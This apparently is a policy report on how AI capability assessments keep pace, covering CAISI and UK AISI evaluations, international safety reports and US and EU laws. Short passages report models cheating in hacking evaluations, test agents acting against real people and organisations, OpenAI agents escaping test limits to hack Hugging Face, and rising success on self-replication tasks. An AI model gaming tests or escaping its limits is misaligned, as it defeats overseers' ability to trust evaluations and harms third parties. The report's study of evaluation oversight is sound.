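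If CAISI had spaced the same evaluations evenly, the newest one would have been out for only 37 days on average. Irregular publication raises that average because more readers arrive during a long gap than a short one. CAISI has no fixed timetable for these evaluations and times them mostly in response to new Chinese models. The limits placed on its publications in 2026 may make them less frequent.

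### The seven-day test

CAISI's fastest evaluation was a joint test with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the result four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. An evaluation published before release can still affect the decision to release, which can't be reversed once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Of the evaluations with known dates, this is the only one published before the model's release.

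UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattack skills. The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far the model gets towards using each flaw to take over a computer. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never reached the last and most dangerous stage, running any code the attacker chooses, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

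The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this as evidence that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once given initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

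Testing quickly produced less evidence. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, whereas other models' scores drew on several benchmarks, so its margin of error was larger. For a warning, speed was probably more important than precision. The main conclusion, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of every other open-weight model, rested on differences far too large to come from chance. A more precise estimate three weeks later would have been of little use to anyone deciding how to respond to the release.

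Z.ai created a similar opportunity when it launched GLM-5.3. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on launch day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, says that Z.ai spent the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners. NIST's list of updates shows that CAISI published its own account only after the weights were out. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, took longer still. Its results, published on 30 October, 77 days after the launch, showed that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

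### Do the scores hold up?

Some of CAISI's tests no longer distinguish well between models. In the July report on GLM-5.2, five models each scored between 95 and 100 percent on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Claude Mythos Preview, which had by far the highest score on ExploitBench, had the lowest on one of the mathematics sets. One of the sets has only 30 problems, so a single mistake lowers a score by more than three points. Yet mathematics counted as much toward the report's overall score as cyberattacks or software engineering, because it was one of four equally weighted domains.

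A test's set-up can affect scores more than the choice of model. CAISI ran the mathematics problems with a prompt that Z.ai supplied and noted that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst of the five models. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent in the 17 July report, with a standard error of 0.9, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 lists GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. The discrepancy is almost three times the stated error, though it does not change the ranking, since Kimi K3 was eight points ahead. A change of two or three points could therefore reflect a change in the test rather than progress.

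CAISI takes reasonable precautions. It runs Chinese models on its own servers so that the developer cannot adjust them, and first checks its setup by reproducing one of the developer's published scores. It gives every model the same text limit on each benchmark and the same simple software for using tools. Using the same software can still be unfair, because developers train their models to work with particular tools, and a model may do worse with CAISI's. American developers switched off some of their safeguards for the tests so that refusals would not lower the scores. The results therefore show what those models could do, rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

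Outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks, which matter most to the argument about leaked tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on the private PortBench, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the scores were 75 and 81 percent. CAISI used PortBench to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but Z.ai cannot examine the tasks. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench. Letting a trusted outside group run the benchmark would be a better check, since a description cannot reveal a faulty task. NIST's face recognition tests are just as secret, but they have covered hundreds of algorithms, many from returning developers, so a systematic fault would have had many more chances to come to light.

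CAISI says in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation that it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is its best defence against the charge of picking favourable tests. This matters because the difference between an eight-month and a two-month lag comes almost entirely from the choice of tests. The defence would be stronger if CAISI published a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation, so that readers could check the claim.

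The commitment also covers only one evaluation at a time, and the suite changed between May and July. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had five domains, including abstract reasoning (tested with ARC-AGI-2). The report on GLM-5.2 dropped abstract reasoning, leaving four domains, and added ExploitBench to the cyber tests. It put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. Compared with the DeepSeek report, China appears to have closed a quarter of the gap in under three months. Some of that may be real, but the change in tests could also have contributed. ARC-AGI-2 was among DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest results, and dropping a test on which Chinese models do badly would shrink the measured gap even if the models had not changed.

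CAISI had lost comparability once before, when it tested how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese government positions. It used more questions than it had for DeepSeek and warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. CAISI solved this problem for several older models by rerunning them on the new questions and reporting the results in the same table. It could do the same for the lag by also publishing the lag measured on the old suite whenever it introduces a new one.

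The statistical method assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, so that one number can sum up each model's ability. Better data would not remove this weakness. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 on one set of mathematics problems, but 40 percent to GPT-5's 74 on a set of hacking tasks. A single ability score hides this difference, and so does a single lag in months. For GLM-5.2, CAISI gave a lag of about four months for cyber skills and six months overall, so the overall figure would mislead a legislator worried about hacking.

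### Costs and contrary figures

A cheaper model can be adopted more widely than a better one, so CAISI also compares prices. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed cost among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the study as proof of American dominance. By May 2026, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI published this result too, which is some evidence that its political superiors do not decide its findings.

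CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. It was the only American model left after CAISI ruled out those that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The two are close in ability, with 749 points against 800, but the comparison leaves out the choice many buyers face between DeepSeek and a more expensive American model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent on FrontierScience and Opus 4.6 scored 72, but the evaluation does not show how much a customer with science questions would save by choosing DeepSeek. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which excludes the hardest work, where a model may cost a great deal and still fail.

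List prices add another uncertainty. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75, but only $0.0145 for input it had processed before, about a fifth of OpenAI's price. Which model is cheaper depends on how often a job reuses the same text. Customers can also run an open-weight model on their own machines and pay neither price.

Other groups have measured the same gap in different ways, and on cyber skills they broadly agree with CAISI. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, matching Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long attacks against simulated networks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it too found the gap narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI,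 a research group, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

These estimates agree on the rough size of the gap but not on whether it is growing or shrinking. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 implies that the best open-weight model in June had the cyber skills of a leading model from February. Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3 places the best open-weight model in August level with the leaders of January or February. If both were right, GLM-5.3 would be no better than its predecessor, but Japan's testers found it more than twice as good at one important skill. Differences of two or three months between testers are probably noise, and a report to Congress should not treat a change of that size as a trend.

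General indices show a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a composite index, gave GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 60 points each in August 2026 and the leading American models 61 to 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a few points near the top of an index can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks, as the mathematics scores do in CAISI's data. In the joint test, Kimi K3 completed no exploits, while the strongest models completed them on about half the tasks.

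CAISI's published series also evaluates only Chinese models. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for such evaluations, and American models have since appeared in the reports only for comparison. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart had published joint tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models. A member of Congress can therefore learn from CAISI how far behind China is, but has to piece together what the most capable American systems can do from the comparison columns. For example, an appendix to the report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, shows Claude Mythos Preview earning 57 percent of the available marks on ExploitBench, against 38 percent for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's score was probably the most important number in the report for anyone concerned with cyber defence.

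## Do the British and international assessments of AI keep pace?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on the newest American models, which CAISI's published evaluations include only for comparison, and it has tested some of them before release. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it carries out ministers' policy. No act of Parliament created it or sets how often it must report. It also has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Governments have also commissioned two international reviews, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of a UN scientific panel. Both summarise published research without doing new tests.

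### How UK AISI tests models

AI companies let the institute's researchers send requests to a model, sometimes before its release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. The researchers test the model on computer-marked questions and hacking puzzles, and on longer tasks in simulated networks. Specialists pose as attackers and try to get past its safeguards. In some trials, people without scientific training attempt laboratory work, some with a model's help and others with only the internet. A model normally attempts each task ten times, and its score is the average success rate across tasks. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 systems.

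Testing models before release can make the information in an assessment almost current. On 26 November 2025, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of behaviour tests on a pre-release version. Officials may learn of findings even sooner, since until December 2025 the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

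This access depends on the companies' goodwill and, in practice, on the US government's. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The interruption lasted only 17 days, but it showed that a request from Washington could end the institute's early access, its main advantage over testers who wait for release day.

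### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was the first public summary of two years of this testing. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of hacking task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
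| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

Some of the most striking results came from laboratory science. Experts scored 44 percent on questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than that, or a little over 80 percent. Non-experts who used a leading model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. (The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9.)

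The institute probably understated the pace of progress. For some models released before 2025, its researchers tested a later, improved version but plotted the score at the original release date, which makes old models look better than they were. They also did not always adapt the software through which a model uses tools. When they spent two weeks improving that software for one leading model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, the kind of gain that rushed testing will usually miss.

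Outsiders can't check the figures, because the institute didn't name the models or their developers. It also withheld details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, which is easy to defend. Leaving out the names is harder to justify, though it may help keep companies cooperative. CAISI names every model it evaluates, so readers can compare its scores with the developers' own.

The AI Security Institute told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. The institute said it was "plausible" that the trend would lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years, but gave no date or probability, so nobody will be able to score that statement either.

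### What the institute publishes between editions

UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but by late November 2026, eleven months after the first, it had not published a second. It published new results on its blog instead, with about 40 posts between January and late October 2026. Some correct the report. In December 2025 the institute said that AI hacking skills were doubling at least every eight months, and in May 2026 it published the estimate of 4.7 months. If it had waited for an annual edition, the old figure would have gone uncorrected for another seven months.

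The blog is much more current on some subjects than others. The institute wrote about hacking repeatedly in 2026, including evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but none of its posts is devoted to updating the report's series on laboratory troubleshooting or self-replication. Those figures describe models that were at least 13 months old by December 2026. If those skills doubled as fast as hacking skills did, they would have grown almost sevenfold in 13 months.

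Posts are also harder to combine into a trend than editions of a single report. In two posts that summer, the institute gave reasons to be cautious about its own earlier numbers. In one, it found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the agent's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. In the other, it reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

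Safety incidents can also interrupt testing. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most evaluation only around 1 October. The paused tests were probably the most informative about the strongest models.

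### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The researchers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 were for people with some technical background, and the hardest 8 were for experts with ten years' experience. The researchers then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 lagged by 4 months on these tasks and by 7 months on a simulated attack against a company network.

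The published range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open-weight model in the study. V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not one of the best hacking models, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind there.

The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also has only eight expert short tasks. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error on those eight is 0.4/√8, or about 14 percentage points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the models attempt the same tasks. The researchers also think they slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because they made no special effort to get the best performance out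 of them.

CAISI's overall figure for the lag was about eight months. The two institutes were measuring different things:

- **The model.** CAISI's figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out about two months before GLM-5.2.
- **The skill.** CAISI also counted science, mathematics, software and abstract reasoning.
- **The calculation.** CAISI measures the distance between two trend lines, whereas UK AISI looks for an earlier model with a similar score.

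Most of the disagreement disappears when the assessments compare the same model on the same skill. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, the lower end of UK AISI's range. The remaining disagreement probably reflects a real difference between kinds of work. UK AISI's Trends Report had already cited outside data that put the gap at four months on an index of well-known benchmarks and at up to eight months on METR's longer tasks. It suggested that developers who trail the leaders may tune their models for famous benchmarks, or that open models cope less well with long tasks. V4 Pro did respectably on short puzzles and poorly on a long attack, which fits the second explanation.

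Defenders care about the lag because it indicates roughly how long they have before today's best hacking tools become available without safeguards. But a lag of four months does not guarantee four months' warning, because the method counts back to the closed model that an open one has just matched, not to the best closed model available. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the AI Security Institute had ever seen, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4 Pro had matched them. The gap could widen again if open-weight developers take longer to match those jumps.

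A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a weaker model could therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry of the same name. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chairs it. UK AISI coordinated an interim version in May 2024, and 96 experts produced the first full edition in January 2025.

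Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the second edition of the report, but the writers kept full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The panel gives only technical feedback, according to the *Second Key Update* (2025), and the writers make no policy recommendations. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Skipping that step makes the AI report quicker to finish, but no government has committed itself to the findings.

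Even so, the first edition was out of date before it appeared. It stopped adding evidence on 5 December 2024 and was published on 29 January 2025, 55 days later. In between, OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. The main text stayed the same, but Bengio added a note under his own name that described the results and warned that progress might stay fast or speed up. He admitted that, until recently, he and many other experts had thought one of the tests was out of reach. The note was a sensible fix, but a reader who went straight to the chapter on capabilities would have missed it.

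By autumn 2025 the chair and his lead writers had concluded that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced a shorter Key Update on capabilities and risks. A second, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

The first update helped less than it could have because it came late in the cycle. The two full editions were published 370 days apart, so without updates the latest edition would have been about six months old on average. The update on 15 October, 259 days into the cycle, cut that average to about three and a half months. Publishing it at the halfway point would have cut the average to about three. The November update dealt with safeguards, so it did not make the evidence on capabilities more current.

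The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India that month. More than 100 experts contributed, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). They focused more narrowly on risks at the frontier of AI capability, and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure was probably out of date within weeks, because METR's 50% time horizon for the best model more than doubled between January and early March.

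The assessment described three possibilities for AI progress to 2030, without saying how likely each was: it could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply. This range fairly reflects expert disagreement, but it does not rule out any outcome.

The summits have done little with the findings. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 dealt mostly with inclusion and sustainability, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The United States later declined to back the 2026 edition of the report.

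### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The resolution calls for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, which the panel presents to an annual meeting of governments. Of the three bodies, only the UN panel has a formal mandate with a fixed interval. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

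The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months later. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities and promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel as a way to close the gap in knowledge about AI.

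Early coverage was respectful. The news agency IPS (2026) reported the panel's view that countries without scientific evidence would be left at a greater disadvantage. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a research centre in Shanghai, noted that the report's authors came from all five UN regional groups. But the governments meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July had only five days to read the report, and it is too early to trace any law or budget to it.

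The yearly interval will be a problem for anyone who wants current information. Even if the panel matched the International AI Safety Report's 55-day delay, its evidence would be almost eight months old on average, and a capability that doubles every five months would have grown about threefold in that time. The panel may still be useful to the many countries that have no testing institute, particularly on questions whose answers change more slowly, such as who benefits from AI.

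Governments also should not treat the two international reports as independent confirmation of each other, because both draw on the same published research and Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

### Speed, access and influence

| | UK AISI | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Government policy | Request by 30 countries, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
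| Production time | As little as a week for one model, about two months for the Trends Report | 55 days after the cut-off (2025 edition) | Under five months from appointment |
| Unreleased models | Yes, when companies agree | No tests of its own | No tests of its own |
| Statements about the future | Warnings without dates | Three paths to 2030 without probabilities | Warning about safeguards |
| Main audience | British ministers, AI companies | AI summits in Paris and India | Annual UN dialogue |

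The Trends Report and the International AI Safety Report took about the same time to finish after their evidence was collected. UK AISI's advantage is that it can publish individual results between editions. Reviews of published research also start from older evidence, because someone has to test a model and write up the results before a reviewer can cite them.

UK AISI has had the most visible influence, through a letter rather than a report. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, saying it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham had the letter published, cited it to a parliamentary committee and announced a Cabinet committee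 on AI. He also promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Burnham had other reasons to act. He had spoken to the heads of two AI companies on 28 November, and officials suspected that AI had helped attackers who forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before. The letter probably shaped what he said more than it caused him to speak. Its route to influence resembles that of OTA's work on air pollution, where committees relied more on analysts they already trusted than on the published study. Like the intelligence agencies' warnings, the letter's central claim has no date by which anyone could judge it wrong.

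A prime minister who lost interest could ignore such letters, and companies could stop sharing models, without breaking any law. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute has not asked for powers of its own. In October it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

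## What AI assessments have lawmakers now ordered?

UK AISI works under ministers' policy and the UN panel under a General Assembly resolution, but American lawmakers have required several AI assessments by law since December 2025. Most are one-time studies of AI that the Pentagon uses or may have to face. None of the main federal measures enacted so far requires an agency to test the best models at fixed intervals and publish the scores. The closest is a bill on China's AI that Congress has not passed.

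### The Pentagon's study of future AI

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and most of the other members are the armed services' seconds-in-command and the department's under secretaries. The committee must meet at least every three months until it expires on 31 December 2027. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

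One of the committee's six duties comes close to tracking AI. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of models and other technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The act lists what to cover, from frontier models to new chip designs, and requires several time horizons. But it does not define AGI, specify the length of the horizons or require probabilities. The Pentagon could therefore comply with either a dated forecast of the longest software task a model will be able to complete or a page saying that progress may slow, continue or speed up.

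The other five duties mostly call for plans, such as a policy on adopting systems more advanced than any that exist today and options for defending against an adversary's AI.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, welcome the committee but doubt that it will do much unless its members put time into it. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members are busy and may hand the work to subordinates, who could draft something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the committee existed, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing within 60 days, and Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even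 one or a few members of Congress could keep the committee working.

The committee has one advantage over OTA because its chairs can change the Pentagon's plans themselves. OTA had to persuade a committee of Congress, which then had to persuade everyone else. If the Deputy Secretary believes a forecast, it could affect the next defence budget without any new law.

### Assessing the models the Pentagon uses

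Section 1533 of the same act covers AI the department already has. It orders a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing models, including test procedures, security requirements and performance standards. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The second deadline is more than 24 months after the act became law, and a capability that doubles every five months would grow about thirtyfold in that time.

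Congress left the performance standards to the team. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly understandable, since a standard written into law can become outdated and be hard to change, as happened with the MTOPS limits on computer exports. They are more critical of the long deadlines, but add that Congress sometimes gives agencies too little time.

The definition of a major system may matter more than the deadlines. It covers systems in operational use that at least 500 people in the department use each year, and it leaves out those used only for research and testing. The most powerful models may well have only a few users at first, so the Pentagon could meet the requirement without assessing them.

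The act sets no interval for the Pentagon to reassess a system. It requires the team to include "time periods for validating" models in the framework, so the team will set the interval. The only yearly reports in section 1533 begin after the team expires at the end of 2030, and they cover its successor's activities.

Congress did better where it tied reporting to events, because the information is then recent when it arrives. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step under section 1533. Under section 1061, it must tell them within 30 days whenever it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. Congress could also require notice within 30 days of a government test in which a model crosses a set capability threshold.

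The act also requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, lawfulness and effectiveness of the AI it buys or builds, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Like section 1533, this requirement will give Congress much more information about the government's own software than about the best models in the world.

### Money to measure the gap with China

The clearest instruction to measure AI is in the 2026 spending law, in which Congress set aside $10 million for NIST to evaluate Chinese models and estimate how far they trail American ones. The money is for work like CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models.

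The $10 million is less than 1 percent of NIST's main research account, which received $1.249 billion under the bill text in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Local projects that members of Congress requested took $405 million of that account, about 40 times the $10 million.

Congress usually puts detailed spending instructions in an explanatory statement printed alongside a bill. The 2026 bill gave its statement the same standing as a report from a House and Senate conference, which agencies normally follow because the same committees decide their next budget. But such an instruction lasts only as long as its money. NIST can spend the money in later years because its research funds don't expire, but the duty to estimate the gap still depends on Congress funding it again.

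### California and the European Union

California and the EU have both tried to keep the definitions in their AI laws current, which is different from measuring AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From the start of 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The legislature would have to pass a bill to change the computing threshold.

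SB 53 also gives the state some information that the federal government lacks. The largest developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents without naming the companies. The assessments and incident reports are the developers' own accounts, and no state laboratory tests the models.

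The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can change this threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months (which they can extend to six). That is probably easier than the American procedure for MTOPS, under which changing the unit itself required a new statute.

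The Commission must use this power "when necessary", but the Act sets no deadline. The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to publish a review of the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Neither review has to report what the best models can do.

Both laws also start from training compute, which, like MTOPS, is a reasonable trigger for a closer look. But a developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a compute threshold would not reflect the difference.

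### A classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

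The order also asked for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials finalised the framework in August. Early that month, Tucker reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were attacking its approach as "ad-hoc" (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

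This is the best design for timely assessment that any American official has produced. The agencies test each new model as it arrives and can do so before release. Thirty days is long enough to learn something, since CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 within a week. The NSA director can raise or lower the threshold without asking Congress. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't train on its tasks.

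The order allows the agencies to share results with developers and researchers but does not require a report to Congress or the public. Because of this secrecy, few outsiders would be able to tell whether the agencies are testing well.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps. The government will miss a model if its developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer three days. The order provides no new money and leaves unclear which agency should do the technical work of building the benchmark. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers a reason to attack those systems.

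An executive order is easy to revoke. Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The companies' participation may also not be fully voluntary. The Service notes in the same analysis that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills.

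### The bill on China's AI

Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* in the U.S. Senate in August 2026. It would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to produce four reports on China's AI, the first within 180 days of enactment and then one a year for three years.

For the Chinese models that matter most to national security, the agencies would have to report benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, and an evaluation of the models' skills in cyberattacks, biology and AI research. They would also compare those models with the best American ones. The bill doesn't name any benchmarks, so the agencies could replace a saturated one without going back to Congress. It also requires a forecast of how many AI chips China will make in the following year, which anyone could check a year later.

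But the models are one of sixteen subjects. The others include chip factories, memory, chip-making machines, design software, public funding, humanoid robots, smuggled chips and China's efforts to shape technical standards. For chip-making machines alone, the agencies would have to report production volumes and specifications in 14 categories. Covering so many items would probably make every edition take longer to produce, including the few pages on models, much as it burdened the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies.

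The bill's requirements are also stricter for chips than for models in two places. The agencies must show trends over at least five years for four industries, from chip factories to design software, but they need not show any trend in what the models can do. Readers could build one from successive reports only if the agencies kept their tests comparable, which CAISI didn't fully manage between May and July. The report as a whole must be unclassified, but only chip output, projected chip output, and the spread of Chinese AI technology abroad have to stay in the public part, so the agencies could move the comparison with American models to a classified annex.

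Much of the information would be hard to get. American testers can download an open-weight model, but not its developer's records of which chips it used or how many requests it has served worldwide. The bill lets the agencies consult companies and researchers but gives them no power to demand anything. For those items, Congress would get intelligence estimates that are hard to check, as those in the China military report already are.

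### Other bills

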